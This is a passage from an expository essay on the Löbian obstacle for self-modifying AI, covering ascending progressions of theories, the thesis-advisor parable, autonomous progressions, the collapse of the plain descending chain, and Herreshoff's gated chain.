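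A more important limit on the theorem here is that the language of arithmetic cannot express whether a program is a genuine notation, because that depends on all the infinite sequences of outputs that might descend from the program. Alexander acknowledges that endless descending chains of theories exist in weaker languages, but argues that they do not apply to AGIs able to understand statements about genuine notations. A parent that trusts its child only about arithmetic lacks the knowledge the proof needs, so the theorem does not rule out an endless chain of arithmetical theories.

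### Whether a very long countdown would be enough

No physical agent will rewrite itself infinitely often. In the discussion of *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, Yudkowsky spoke of making "a billion successive self-modifications" safely. An agent that starts with T_n for n = 1 billion can license exactly a billion successors, so why would anyone want more?

A high starting point makes the theory little harder to specify. The program that lists the axioms of T_1000000000 can be barely longer than the one for T_7, because the two can differ only in the number they contain. If PA is sound, every T_n is sound too, so the extra axioms add no new risk of error. For the version built on ZFC, Fallenstein and Soares derive the consistency of every finite level from the single assumption that a strongly inaccessible cardinal, a very large kind of infinite set, exists.

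Every step gives up theorems, including the consistency of the successor's theory, but an agent far above the bottom loses little that it is likely to need. Goodstein's theorem, for example, remains provable until the last step, from T_1 to T_0. If the progression starts from ZFC, even the final agent can do most ordinary mathematics. The loss is serious in principle, because it accumulates and no descendant can reverse it by the licensing argument, but a large starting number keeps it from affecting everyday mathematics for a long time.

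Another objection is that a small change uses up a step just as a large one does. Fallenstein and Soares expect an agent to modify itself regularly while leaving most of its architecture intact, but replacing one sorting routine with a faster one uses up a step, and so does leaving the code alone. An agent that never improves itself therefore still reaches T_0.

A larger n can deal with this too. An agent that makes a million decisions a second for ten billion years makes about 3 × 10²³ of them, so starting at T_n with n = 10²⁴ provides more than enough levels. If a machine only has to be able to justify its actions for some fixed period, a long countdown is sufficient.

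Increasing n does not let an agent license an exact copy of itself. An agent that uses T_n with n = 10²⁴ still cannot license a copy with the same goal, verifier and axioms. It can license a copy with n reduced by one, although nothing about the agent's goal or skill makes that copy any safer.

The same problem arises between agents that already exist. Fallenstein's *Naturalistic trust among AIs* (2013) describes an AI that uses PA and comes across a theorem prover, also using PA, whose display shows a lemma the AI needs. The AI can establish that the prover works correctly, and so that PA proves the lemma, but it cannot conclude that the lemma is true. The same would happen if both used T_1000. If the AI used T_1000 and the prover used T_999, the AI could rely on the prover but not vice versa, so two agents on a progression can never fully trust each other.

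An agent can even have this trouble with its own records. A commenter on *Naturalistic trust among AIs* imagined an AI that restarts and finds a note on its hard drive saying that a proof of some statement exists. If the proof is missing, the AI is in the same position as if the note had come from another machine with the same source code.

These problems remain however high the agent starts, because its ability to approve successors depends on its height above T_0, and every successor must be closer to T_0 than its parent. The theories of an ascending progression are labelled by ordinals, which cannot descend forever, so an endless line of successors needs a different arrangement of theories. If theories could form a list without a bottom, like 0, −1, −2, −3 and so on, with each one proving the next one sound, every agent could license a successor with as many further steps available as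 it had itself.

### What the bottom protects against

Having a bottom is useful, as Fallenstein illustrates with the parable of the thesis advisor's theorem. A young mathematician mentions a surprising theorem. When a listener asks for the proof, she says she heard the theorem from her thesis advisor. She has checked carefully that her advisor uses the same system of reasoning as she does and states a theorem only after verifying a proof. The listener asks how the advisor proved it, and learns that the advisor heard it from her own advisor, after making the same checks.

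In the story, the past has no beginning, and the line of advisors goes back forever. Every mathematician has the same proof of the theorem: "my advisor has proved this, and whatever my advisor proves is true". None of them has ever proved it from the axioms. They would have the same grounds for accepting the theorem if it were 0 = 1.

On an ascending progression this cannot happen. A mathematician who uses T_7 may accept a theorem from an advisor who uses T_6, who may have accepted it from one who uses T_5, and so on. A mathematician who uses T_0 cannot appeal to the soundness of an advisor's theory and must prove the theorem directly. So after at most seven steps, the line reaches someone who proved the theorem without relying on an advisor.

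Fallenstein concludes that any satisfactory way around the Löbian obstacle must leave only finitely many links between the person who accepts a theorem and the person who proved it. Something must decrease along these links. In the progression it is the strength of the theory, but it can also be a simple count. Fallenstein takes the example of a count from a suggestion by Nik Weaver, in which an agent may act on a proof that an action is safe, on a proof that such a proof exists, and so on.

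Suppose every theorem prover uses PA and displays, with each theorem, the number of times "it is provable that" comes before it. A prover that learned the theorem from a display showing 1584 must show at least 1585. Following the numbers back leads to a direct proof after finitely many steps, even though all the provers have the same axioms. But if a prover leaves out the number, the AI cannot use its theorem, because it knows only that some number of layers exists. It still cannot rely on another system that reasons exactly as it does.

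Fallenstein expected Yudkowsky to object that the problem arises only in infinitely large worlds, which cause many other problems. Fallenstein's reply was that PA and ZFC can describe such worlds using ordinary mathematics, so a reasoning system has to handle them even if the real world is finite. If all the advisors use a theory that has its own soundness schema among its axioms, we can translate the story of how they came to accept 0 = 1 into a formal proof of a contradiction in that theory. The infinite past helps us find the contradiction, but the theory is inconsistent whatever the real world is like.

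A commenter pointed out that the parable concerns trust in ancestors, whereas a self-modifying agent needs to trust its successors. Fallenstein and Soares describe a case involving successors, in which an agent wants a button to be pressed and does not care when. At each moment it can press the button or wait and leave the decision to its successor. It presses by default and waits only if it can prove that the button will still get pressed.

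If the agent uses T_7 and its successor uses T_6, the agent can prove that the button will get pressed even if it waits. The successor will either press the button or wait because it has a proof in T_6 that the button will get pressed, and T_7 proves that T_6 is sound. So the agent waits, and its successor can wait for the same reason. After seven delays, the decision reaches an agent that uses T_0. There is no theory below T_0 for that agent to trust, so it cannot justify another delay this way and presses the button.

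## Whether a successor's theory can be stronger than its parent's

On an ascending progression, every successor uses a weaker theory than its parent. This holds however we arrange the theories, not just in Turing's and Feferman's progressions, where each new theory includes the old ones by design. If a parent fully trusts its successor's theory, the parent's own theory already proves everything the successor's does.

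Fallenstein gave a short proof of this in an online exchange. Suppose T proves the soundness schema of T′, and T′ proves φ.

1. Some number n is the code of a proof of φ in T′.
2. PA can check that code, so T, which contains PA, proves "T′ proves φ".
3. T also proves "if T′ proves φ, then φ", which is one case of the soundness schema.
4. So T proves φ.

For example, an agent that uses PA might want a successor that also has Goodstein's theorem as an axiom. If PA fully trusted the successor's theory, PA would prove Goodstein's theorem, which it doesn't. The proof never uses the soundness of T, although a commenter in the exchange thought the result depended on it. The proof requires only a program that lists the axioms of T′, so that PA can check proofs in T′.

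Substituting 0 = 1 for φ in the schema shows that T also proves Con(T′). If T is consistent, T′ cannot prove Con(T′), by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. A consistent theory can therefore fully trust only strictly weaker theories.

This also applies to a list of theories with no bottom. Such a list would let the line of successors continue forever, but each theory would still contain all those after it, so the top theory would contain the whole list. The commenter concluded that the other theories were useless, because an agent could use the top one for everything. Fallenstein replied that adding the statement that the top theory is consistent gives a still stronger theory, so by the same reasoning nobody should use the top theory, or PA. The lower theories are useful because a parent can license successors that use them.

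### Why trust cannot run in a circle

Suppose an agent that uses T builds a helper that uses U, and wants the helper to be able to rebuild the agent later. If T fully trusts U and U fully trusts T, then T proves everything that U proves, including the soundness of T, so T is inconsistent. Adding more agents to the circle doesn't help, because each theory proves everything the next one proves, and T still proves its own soundness.

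Limited trust also fails, because consistent theories cannot form a circle in which each proves the next consistent (Łełyk and Walsh 2025, *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies*). With two theories, suppose T proves Con(U) and U proves Con(T). Since T proves U consistent, T also proves U's Π1 theorems, including Con(T). T therefore proves its own consistency, which makes it inconsistent.

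So the helper cannot license a copy of the agent that built it, even if both agents have only Π1 goals.

### Three measures of strength

So far, "weaker" has meant proving fewer theorems. Logicians also compare theories by consistency strength and by proof-theoretic ordinal, and the three measures can give different orderings.

Comparing the theorems of two theories often doesn't show which is stronger. The continuum hypothesis says that no set is larger than the set of natural numbers and smaller than the set of real numbers. ZFC plus this hypothesis and ZFC plus its negation each prove something that the other refutes.

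In *On the hierarchy of natural theories*, Walsh (2021) defines a theory T as having at least the consistency strength of a theory U if a suitable base theory, such as PA, proves "if T is consistent, then U is consistent". *The behavior of higher proof theory I* (2024) notes that ZFC, ZFC plus the continuum hypothesis and ZFC plus its negation are all equally strong by this measure.

The proof-theoretic ordinal measures how long an ordering can be if the theory proves that it is a well-ordering. In the most common version, it is the smallest ordinal above the lengths of all the computable orderings for which the theory has such a proof. For PA this is ε0, the first ordinal above ω, ω^ω, ω^(ω^ω) and all the taller towers. (Well-ordering is a property that concerns arbitrary sets of numbers, so the definition uses a version of PA with variables for sets.)

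Gerhard Gentzen proved PA consistent by using induction along ε0. This suggests defining a theory's ordinal more simply, as the length of the shortest ordering along which induction proves the theory consistent. *Automatic structures and the problem of natural well-orderings* (Beklemishev and Pakhomov, 2024) describes a counterexample found by Georg Kreisel. His ordering keeps the natural numbers in their usual order unless some n codes a proof of a contradiction in ZF (ZFC without the axiom of choice), in which case it reverses the order of all the numbers after n. If ZF is consistent, nothing is reversed, and the ordering has length ω. If ZF is inconsistent, the numbers after n form an endless descent. Induction along this ordering therefore proves Con(ZF), and the same construction would assign the ordinal ω to every consistent theory.

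The standard definition avoids this problem but is coarse, because adding a true statement of arithmetic to a theory never changes its ordinal. PA and PA plus Con(ZF) both have the ordinal ε0, although, as Beklemishev and Pakhomov say, their consistency strengths are vastly different. Even adding Goodstein's theorem to PA leaves the ordinal at ε0.

Counting the consistency steps needed to match a theory's Π1 theorems gives a more sensitive measure. According to *Pi^0_1 ordinal analysis beyond first order arithmetic* (2012), this count gives PA the ordinal ε0 and PA plus Con(PA) the ordinal ε0·2. But the count depends on choosing a natural system of ordinal notations, and nobody has a general definition of "natural".

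Walsh's *A robust proof-theoretic well-ordering* (2022) confirms that ranking theories by the standard ordinal does not always give the same order as ranking them by consistency strength or comparing their Π1 theorems. The common measures do agree, however, on the theories that mathematicians use in practice, and the paper describes the search for an explanation. The theories that self-modifying agents need are less typical because they contain deliberately added consistency statements.

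### How PA plus Con(ZF) can license ZF

The theory PA plus Con(ZF) consists of ordinary arithmetic and one extra Π1 axiom. If ZF is consistent, the two theories compare as follows.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Theorems of arithmetic | neither theory contains the other |
| Consistency strength | PA plus Con(ZF) is stronger |
| Proof-theoretic ordinal | ZF has a far larger one |

PA plus Con(ZF) proves Con(ZF), which ZF cannot prove. ZF proves Goodstein's theorem, but PA plus Con(ZF) does not, because Con(ZF) is a true Π1 statement and the theorem does not follow from PA and true Π1 statements.

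PA plus Con(ZF) has strictly greater consistency strength than ZF. If ZF were inconsistent, PA could prove that it was, so PA plus Con(ZF) would be inconsistent too. PA can prove this implication, so PA plus Con(ZF) is at least as strong as ZF. If PA could also prove the converse, that the consistency of ZF implies the consistency of PA plus Con(ZF), then PA plus Con(ZF) would prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out if the theory is consistent.

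ZF's ordinal is larger than ε0 because ZF proves that ε0 and much longer orderings are well-ordered. It is hard to express how much larger it is. Walsh wrote in 2021 that ordinal analysis, the branch of logic that calculates these ordinals, had not yet reached full second-order arithmetic, which is far weaker than ZF.

Suppose a parent uses PA plus Con(ZF) and has the goal "do not destroy the world". If actions are checkable, Fallenstein's argument from consistency applies. The parent has Con(ZF) as an axiom, so it can rely on every safety claim that ZF proves and can license a successor that uses ZF. The successor can then use most of ordinary mathematics in its safety proofs. For example, it might use Goodstein's theorem, which its parent cannot prove, as a lemma.

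However, the successor cannot prove any action safe that the parent's theory could not also prove safe. Given a proof in ZF that an action is safe, the parent can check the proof and use Con(ZF) to conclude that the action is safe. The parent's theory therefore still proves everything the successor's theory proves among the statements on which the parent trusts the successor. On other statements, the successor's theory can be stronger. The parent cannot trust ZF on all of them, because it could then prove Goodstein's theorem, which its own theory cannot prove.

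The successor, which uses ZF, cannot license an agent that uses PA plus Con(ZF), as its parent does. It would need to prove in ZF that PA plus Con(ZF) is consistent. ZF also proves that if PA plus Con(ZF) is consistent, then so is ZF, so ZF would prove its own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, ZF cannot do this if it is consistent. An agent that uses ZF can license one that uses PA, since ZF proves that PA is sound, but adding Con(ZF) to the PA agent's axioms prevents this.

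The same reasoning shows that a consistent theory has greater consistency strength than any theory it proves consistent. Consistency strength therefore falls at every step of the line. The ordinal, however, can rise, as it does from PA plus Con(ZF) to ZF, or stay the same, as it eventually does along one of the endless chains. Unlike ordinals, consistency strength can fall forever, although Walsh notes that all the known endless descending sequences of consistent theories rely on self-reference or similar tricks.

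### A successor that proves nothing new

Perhaps a parent could approve a different theory by showing that the difference is harmless. One theory is conservative over another for some kind of statement if it proves no statements of that kind that the other doesn't. For example, Gödel's work on the axiom of choice implies that ZFC is conservative over ZF for statements of arithmetic, and PA can prove this. Can a parent that uses ZF then license a successor that uses ZFC?

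By conservativity, a parent that uses ZF can prove that if ZFC proves an action safe, then ZF proves it safe. But to license the successor, the parent must also prove that if ZF proves the action safe, the action is safe. This would require the parent to trust its own theory, which Löb's theorem rules out.

Proofs of relative consistency have the same limitation. ZF proves that if ZF is consistent, then so is ZFC, but it cannot prove that ZF is consistent.

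Either kind of result is useful to a parent that already trusts the weaker theory. For a Π1 goal, an agent that uses PA plus Con(ZF) can license a successor that uses ZFC, because it can derive the consistency of ZFC from its axiom Con(ZF).

### Whether an agent could simply climb

People do not seem to have this difficulty. A mathematician who accepts PA will usually accept that PA is consistent, then that PA plus Con(PA) is consistent, and so on. An agent might do the same, starting with PA and moving to a stronger theory whenever it needs one.

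The containment result means that the agent could not use the licensing argument to justify moving to a stronger theory, so the justification has to come from something other than a proof in PA.

Many philosophers accept the implicit commitment thesis. In Walter Dean's version, which Halbach quotes, anyone who accepts the axioms of a mathematical theory is thereby committed to further statements that the axioms do not prove. These usually include statements that the theory is consistent or sound.

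*A theory of implicit commitment* (2022), by Mateusz Łełyk and Carlo Nicolai, derives a commitment to the soundness schema from two simpler principles, Invariance and Reflection, which *Implicit Commitment in a General Setting* (2023) studies further. Under Invariance, a person's commitments stay the same if we rewrite the axioms in a way that demonstrably leaves the theorems unchanged. Under Reflection, anyone who accepts a theory that proves "for every n, φ(n) is an axiom of this theory" is committed to "for every n, φ(n)".

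For each particular n, PA proves "if n is the code of a proof of φ in PA, then φ".

1. Add all of these sentences to PA as axioms. The theorems stay the same, because PA already proved each sentence.
2. By invariance, a person who accepts PA has the same commitments as someone who accepts the longer list of axioms.
3. The new theory proves that for every n, the sentence about n is one of its axioms.
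4. By reflection, the person is committed to "for every n, if n is the code of a proof of φ in PA, then φ".

The last line is the statement that if PA proves φ, then φ. The same steps work for formulas with a variable, which gives the whole soundness schema. The two principles together yield statements that PA cannot prove, although each alone can be read in a way that adds nothing to PA. But both are claims about what a person who accepts PA should accept, and neither is an axiom or a theorem of PA, so an agent that acts only on proofs in PA would have no reason to follow them.

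### Objections to implicit commitment

Dean argues that some views about the foundations of mathematics justify accepting a particular theory and nothing stronger. He calls such theories epistemically stable. If they exist, a person can accept one without being committed to its consistency. *In Defense of the Implicit Commitment Thesis* (2022) responds to this argument. *Implicit commitments of instrumental acceptance* (Castaldo and Głowacki, 2024) argues that people who accept a theory only as a useful instrument have some implicit commitments, but weaker ones than people who accept it as a foundation. A program that checks proofs because its designers told it to is arguably closer to the instrumental case.

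Halbach suspects that implicit commitment is "a delusion". On this account, people who accept PA quickly assume that some structure satisfies its axioms, or adopt a theory of truth for its sentences. They use this extra assumption to prove informally that PA is sound, then forget that they assumed it. If so, a mathematician who seems to infer Con(PA) from PA alone has used something stronger than PA.

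Repeatedly strengthening a theory can also lead to contradiction. PA plus "PA is inconsistent" is a consistent theory, but adding the axiom that this theory is consistent produces a contradiction. Halbach gives a less obvious example, which starts with PA and adds a predicate for truth. Under the added axioms, the negation of a sentence is true exactly when the sentence is not, and similar clauses cover "and" and "for every". The resulting theory proves the same arithmetical sentences as PA, and Halbach considers it reasonable. Each later theory adds the axiom that everything the previous one proves is true. After any finite number of steps, every arithmetical sentence the theory proves is still true. But the union of these theories proves of each number that it has a certain property, and also proves that some number lacks it. Adding the axiom that everything the union proves is true then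 gives a contradiction.

Moving from PA to stronger theories by adding soundness schemas is safe if PA is sound. An agent's designers may well believe that PA is sound and allow the agent to do this. They would then be relying on their own trust in PA, and the agent would no longer be acting only on what it can prove.

Similarly, the post *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* argues that an agent which reasons in a logic L must believe that L is sound, even though L cannot prove it, and that this belief lets the agent rely on proofs in L from any source. A commenter replied that the belief in effect gives the agent a stronger logic L′, which can prove L sound but not L′ itself. Such an agent can trust others that use L, but not others that share its belief in L. The poster answered that a subordinate only has to produce correct proofs in L and needs no beliefs about them. That is enough for delegating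 proofs, but a subordinate without the belief cannot rely on a subordinate of its own, just like an agent at T_0 whose parent uses T_1.

### Feferman's autonomous progressions

An agent that moves to stronger and stronger theories also needs to know how far it may go. Turing's completeness theorem shows why allowing every notation is dangerous, since a theory at a false notation can prove anything. Kreisel suggested in 1958 that a person should move to the theory at a notation only after proving that the notation is genuine. Progressions with this restriction are called autonomous, and Feferman worked out how far one of them reaches.

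Feferman and Kreisel wanted to describe predicative mathematics, which never defines a set in terms of a collection that includes it. The progression starts with a theory S_0 of numbers and sets of numbers, such as ACA_0. If S_0 proves that a is a genuine notation, one may use S_a, which comes from S_0 by adding soundness schemas repeatedly up to a. If S_a proves that b is a genuine notation, one may use S_b, and so on.

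This can take the person to ε0 and then to much larger ordinals, but every ordinal the person can reach in finitely many moves is smaller than the ordinal Γ0. Feferman and Kurt Schütte independently identified Γ0 as the limit of predicative reasoning, and most logicians accept this.

Under the autonomy condition, a rule allows the person to move from S_a to S_b once S_a proves that b is a genuine notation. If b stands for a larger ordinal than a, S_a cannot also prove that S_b is sound, because it would then prove its own soundness.

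Weaver, in *Predicativity beyond Gamma_0*, objects that the proof isn't enough to conclude that S_b is sound. It shows that induction along b works for sets, but the conclusion requires induction over the notations c up to b for the property "all theorems of S_c are true". The theory's language cannot express that property, so someone who accepts only predicative reasoning has no obvious way to make the inference.

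Weaver's main complaint assumes that the person can make the inference anyway. The person then follows this rule.

*Once you have proved that a is a genuine notation, you may accept whatever S_a proves.*

Weaver asks why a person who accepts every application of the rule should not also accept the corresponding general statement.

*For every a, if a is a genuine notation, then whatever S_a proves is true.*

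The general statement, taken as a schema with one axiom for each formula, lets the person get past Γ0. There is a sequence of notations a_0, a_1, a_2, ... whose ordinals approach Γ0, and for each n the theory at a_n proves that a_(n+1) is genuine. From the general statement, the person can conclude that if a_n is genuine, so is a_(n+1). By ordinary induction, every a_n is genuine, and so is a notation for Γ0. Weaver concludes that no coherent position would lead someone to accept every ordinal below Γ0 but not Γ0 itself.

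Kreisel had replied to this kind of objection that the general statement involves the concept of predicative proof, which is not part of predicative mathematics. Weaver answers that each application of the rule involves the same concept. Kreisel also seems to have argued that nobody can survey the whole sequence of proofs, because the later ones use sets that are not yet available at the earlier stages. Weaver says that by that standard a person could not even reach stage ω, which requires a general argument about all the finite stages. Feferman later proposed systems that avoid ordinals, but according to Weaver he never answered the objection to his original systems. Weaver raises the objection again in *Hierarchies of Tarskian truth predicates* (2022).

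For a self-modifying agent, the difference between the rule and the general statement matters more than the exact position of the limit. An agent with the rule can move to S_a after proving that a is genuine. But before it builds a successor that will follow the rule, it needs a guarantee about every notation the successor might reach, which only the general statement provides. If the designers add that statement as an axiom schema, however, the agent has a new theory, and a successor with the same axioms would use it too. By Löb's theorem, the agent cannot trust this new theory. Weaver's argument may show that people can get past Γ0, but it does not give any theory a proof of its own soundness.

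### A rule that cannot become an axiom

Turning the rule into an axiom leads directly to a contradiction in another of Weaver's systems. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (Weaver 2013) adds to PA a predicate "assertible", which roughly means that a sentence has a perfect justification. One axiom, called capture, is that if A holds, then A is assertible. The theory proves that all its own theorems are assertible, and that its own consistency is assertible. To go on to prove its consistency, it would need the converse of capture, which Weaver calls release (if A is assertible, then A holds).

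Let L be a sentence equivalent to "L is not assertible".

1. If L holds, it is assertible by capture, but L says that it isn't. So L is false.
2. With release as an axiom, if L were assertible, L would hold. Since L is false, it is not assertible.
3. But "L is not assertible" is equivalent to L, so L holds, which contradicts step 1.

Weaver's earlier systems include a rule called release, which lets someone who has proved that A is assertible conclude A. A person who accepts such a system without the rule can come to accept proofs that use it once, then proofs that use it twice, and so on. Each extension depends on the person's judgment that the previous proofs were good.

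## Reversing the direction of trust

Every theory in an ascending progression trusts the ones below it, so a line of successors must end by T_0. To get an endless line, we can instead number the theories 0, 1, 2, ... and have each trust the next. The simplest version is the plain chain, in which P_n consists of PA and the soundness schema of P_(n+1). An agent using P_0 could license a successor using P_1, which could license one using P_2, and so on without end.

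| | Ascending progression | Plain chain |
|---|---|---|
| Source of trust | T_n contains the soundness schema of T_(n−1) | P_n contains the soundness schema of P_(n+1) |
| An agent at 7 can license | agents at 6 and below | agents at 8 and above |
| Longest line from 7 | 7 successors | no limit |
| Last theory | T_0 | none |

In both arrangements the parent's theory contains the successor's, so strength never rises along the line, although the numbers in the plain chain do. But every P_n contains PA by definition and trusts another theory that contains PA, so no descendant would end up like the agent at T_0, which has arithmetic but no theory to trust.

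### A definition without a first case

The definition looks circular. We need P_1 to define P_0, and P_2 to define P_1, and there is no last theory to start from. Turing's and Feferman's progressions avoid this because each of their theories refers only to earlier ones.

However, a program can write down a sentence about a list of axioms without producing the list. Let e be a program that receives a number n and prints the axioms of PA, and then prints this sentence for each formula φ:

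*for every x, if the theory that e lists on input n + 1 proves φ(x), then φ(x).*

The program needs its own code to write the sentence, and Kleene's recursion theorem supplies that code, as it did for the program in Turing's completeness theorem. On input 0, e only prints sentences that mention the number 1, and never has to run itself on input 1. So e lists a definite set of axioms for each n, and P_n is the theory with those axioms.

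That makes the definition legitimate, but it gives nobody a reason to believe the axioms. In an ascending progression, a person starts with a theory they accept and then adds trust in it. Visser (1988) wrote in *A descending hierarchy of reflection principles* that descending hierarchies "rest on presumption". The first theory includes the claim that the second is sound, the second includes the claim that the third is, and so on, with no last theory to support the rest. Visser called such theories "thoroughly ungrounded" and wanted to study them for that reason.

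### Why the plain chain collapses

Every theory in the plain chain is inconsistent. To see why, suppose P_0 had a proof of 0 = 1. It would use axioms of PA and axioms of the form "if P_1 proves φ(x), then φ(x)". If we raise every index in the proof by one, the axioms about P_1 become axioms about P_2, which are axioms of P_1. The last line, 0 = 1, has no index and doesn't change, so we now have a proof of 0 = 1 in P_1.

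PA can describe this procedure and verify that it works for every proof, so P_0 can prove the following.

1. If P_0 proves 0 = 1, then P_1 proves 0 = 1, by the shift.
2. If P_1 proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1, by an axiom of P_0.
3. So if P_0 proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1.

Line 3 amounts to the consistency of P_0. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, P_0 is inconsistent, and the same argument applies to P_1, P_2 and all the others.

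The shift needs care because φ can itself be about theories in the chain, in which case its indices must shift too. Löb's theorem gives the same result without rewriting any proofs. Let I be the statement "every theory in the plain chain is inconsistent".

1. Assume that PA proves I.
2. Every P_n contains PA, so every P_n proves that P_(n+1) is inconsistent.
3. Every P_n also proves that P_(n+1) is consistent, because its soundness schema includes the case of 0 = 1.
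4. So every P_n is inconsistent, which is what I says.

PA can carry out these steps. It therefore proves "if PA proves I, then I", and by Löb's theorem it proves I.

The collapse happens because the chain looks the same from every position. P_1 stands in the same relation to P_2 as P_0 does to P_1, so trusting the next theory is as bad as trusting oneself. In an ascending progression, the positions differ because there is no theory below T_0. We can't turn a proof in T_1 into a proof in T_0 by lowering the indices, since the axioms about T_0 would have to become axioms about a theory that doesn't exist. The endless line of thesis advisors in *Naturalistic trust among AIs* has the same structure as the plain chain.

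### A second route to the collapse

At MIRI's workshop in December 2013, Will Sawin, with some help from Fallenstein, proved a general theorem about circular definitions of theories. Stiennon wrote it up in *Recursively-Defined Logical Theories Are Well-Defined*. The theorem covers any definition of the form "T_n is PA plus certain axioms", where the axioms can mention provability in any theory of the family, including later ones. A solution is a family of theories for which PA can prove, in a single statement covering every n, that the definition is satisfied.

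*Uniqueness theorem.* Any two solutions of such a definition have the same theorems at every n.

The proof uses Löb's theorem again. Let U_0, U_1, U_2, … and V_0, V_1, V_2, … be two solutions.

1. Assume that PA proves "for every n, U_n and V_n have the same theorems".
2. Every U_n contains PA, so U_n proves this as well.
3. The axioms of U_n mention provability in the U theories. By line 2, U_n proves that each axiom is equivalent to the matching axiom about the V theories.
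4. So U_n proves all the axioms of V_n, and therefore all its theorems.
5. The same argument with U and V exchanged shows that V_n proves all the theorems of U_n.

PA can carry out this argument, so it proves that if the two solutions provably agree, then they agree. By Löb's theorem, PA proves that they agree, and since PA is sound, they do.

Ordinary induction would give the same result if each theory mentioned only earlier ones. As Stiennon notes, the theorem is interesting because it still holds when the references never reach a starting point. The theorem also removes a difficulty that troubled Turing, which is that two programs for the same ordinal in an ascending progression can lead to different theories one step later. If PA can show that two programs satisfy the same circular definition, their theories always have the same theorems.

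To apply the theorem to the plain chain, we only need to find one solution. Let every U_n be the inconsistent theory. This theory proves every φ, so PA plus its soundness schema also proves every φ. The inconsistent theories therefore satisfy the definition, and by uniqueness they are the only solution.

Stiennon offers another solution that may explain more. Let every U_n be U, the theory whose axioms are PA and U's own soundness schema. This constant family also satisfies the definition. The plain chain is therefore the same as a single theory that proves its own soundness, repeated forever, which Gödel's theorem had already ruled out.

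The uniqueness theorem also implies Löb's theorem. Suppose T proves "if T proves φ, then φ". Then T satisfies the definition "the axioms of T, together with 'if this theory proves φ, then φ'". T plus φ satisfies it too, because that theory proves φ, and the extra axiom then yields φ. By uniqueness, T and T plus φ have the same theorems, so T proves φ. This isn't an independent proof, since the proof of uniqueness uses Löb's theorem. Stiennon suggests regarding the two theorems as alternative formulations of one result.

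### The same reversal with truth predicates

Abram Demski tried to reverse a different tower in the post *Waterfall Truth Predicates*. Alfred Tarski had proved that arithmetic cannot define truth for its own sentences. The usual remedy is to add a series of predicates True_0, True_1, True_2 and so on. For each sentence φ that uses only truth predicates with indices lower than n, there is an axiom "True_n holds of φ exactly when φ". Demski applied the same axioms to sentences that use only truth predicates with indices higher than n.

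This arrangement resembles Yablo's paradox, which consists of an endless list of sentences that each read "All later sentences on this list are false." Suppose the first sentence is true. Then every later sentence is false, including the second. But the second sentence is true, because every sentence after it is false, and this is a contradiction. So the first sentence is false, and by the same reasoning so is every other sentence on the list. But if every sentence after the first is false, the first is true, which is again a contradiction.

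Demski expected that reasoning of this kind would produce a contradiction in the reversed theory, but sketched a different argument. One can use True_n to prove that the part of the theory concerning only higher truth predicates is sound. The parts for successive n would form a plain chain, so the theory would be inconsistent. Demski had not checked this argument in detail.

### The gated chain

Marcello Herreshoff found a way to keep the reversed direction of trust without the collapse. In the gated chain, D_n consists of PA and the following axiom for each formula φ:

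*if ψ(n), then for every x, if D_(n+1) proves φ(x), then φ(x).*

The condition ψ(n), or gate, is the statement "n is not the code of a proof of a contradiction in ZF". It has nothing to do with agents or their goals. For any particular n, a program can decode n and check whether the result is such a proof. If ZF is consistent, no n encodes one, and PA proves each ψ(n) by the same calculation.

An agent that uses D_7 can therefore prove ψ(7), and with it the whole soundness schema of D_8, which completes the argument for licensing a successor that uses D_8. The successor's code can be the parent's with the 7 changed to an 8. The parent can also skip ahead to a successor that uses D_100, because D_7 trusts D_8, D_8 trusts D_9, and so on, and each theory contains the next. The agent at D_100 has as many possible descendants as the agent at D_8, whereas skipping on an ascending progression shortens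 the line of descendants.

PA proves every instance ψ(0), ψ(1), ψ(2), …, but it cannot prove "for every n, ψ(n)", which is Con(ZF). ZF proves everything PA does, so if PA proved Con(ZF), ZF would prove its own consistency.

The argument from Löb's theorem fails because of this gap. Assume PA proves that every D_n is inconsistent. Then every D_n proves that D_(n+1) is inconsistent. To reach a contradiction, D_n must also prove that D_(n+1) is consistent, which requires a proof of ψ(n). Each n has such a proof, but the argument has to work inside PA, and PA cannot prove that every n has one.

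The index shift fails for a similar reason. It turns a step that relies on ψ(n) into a step that relies on ψ(n+1). PA cannot prove that ψ(n+1) holds whenever ψ(n) does, because it could then prove Con(ZF) by induction from ψ(0).

If every theory in the chain were inconsistent, the definition of the gated chain would still hold at each particular n, because PA proves ψ(n) and the axioms would then yield every φ. But a solution must satisfy the definition provably, in a single statement covering all n, and PA cannot prove that statement. The inconsistent family is therefore not a solution in Stiennon's sense, so the uniqueness theorem doesn't force the D_n to be inconsistent.

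Łełyk and Walsh report a theorem of Harvey Friedman, Craig Smoryński and Robert Solovay that applies to any endless chain of theories that contain PA and that a program can list. If PA proves the single statement "for every n, the nth theory proves the next one consistent", the theories cannot all be consistent. The proof uses the same argument from Löb's theorem that ruled out the plain chain. In the gated chain, PA can prove that D_7 proves D_8 consistent, and likewise for every other consecutive pair, but it can't prove the general statement. PA can't rule out that the gate fails at some enormous number, which would end the chain there.

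The gate is the same kind of test as the one in Turing's completeness theorem, except that failing Turing's test had to produce an inconsistent theory, whereas failing the gate leaves plain PA.

The gate has to concern a theory like ZF, whose inconsistency would not by itself make PA inconsistent. Suppose instead that ψ(n) were the statement that n does not code a proof of a contradiction in PA, and assume again that PA proves every theory in the chain inconsistent. If ψ(n) is false for some n, PA is inconsistent, and so is every theory that contains it. If ψ(n) is true for every n, PA proves each instance, so each theory proves the next one both consistent and inconsistent. The theories are inconsistent either way, and this argument can be formalized in PA, so Löb's theorem rules out this chain too.

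### If the gate failed at 3

The consistency of the gated chain depends on what would happen if ZF were inconsistent. Suppose 3 is the smallest number that codes a proof of a contradiction in ZF. A real code would be much larger, but a small number makes the pattern easy to see.

PA can decode 3 and refute ψ(3). Each special axiom of D_3 begins "if ψ(3)", so PA already proves it, and D_3 has the same theorems as PA. Since ψ(2) still holds, D_2 trusts D_3. The rest of the argument proceeds one theory at a time.

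| Theory | Gate | Contents | Level of the ascending progression |
|---|---|---|---|
| D_3 | fails | PA | T_0 |
| D_2 | holds | PA and the soundness schema of D_3 | T_1 |
| D_1 | holds | PA and the soundness schema of D_2 | T_2 |
| D_0 | holds | PA and the soundness schema of D_1 | T_3 |

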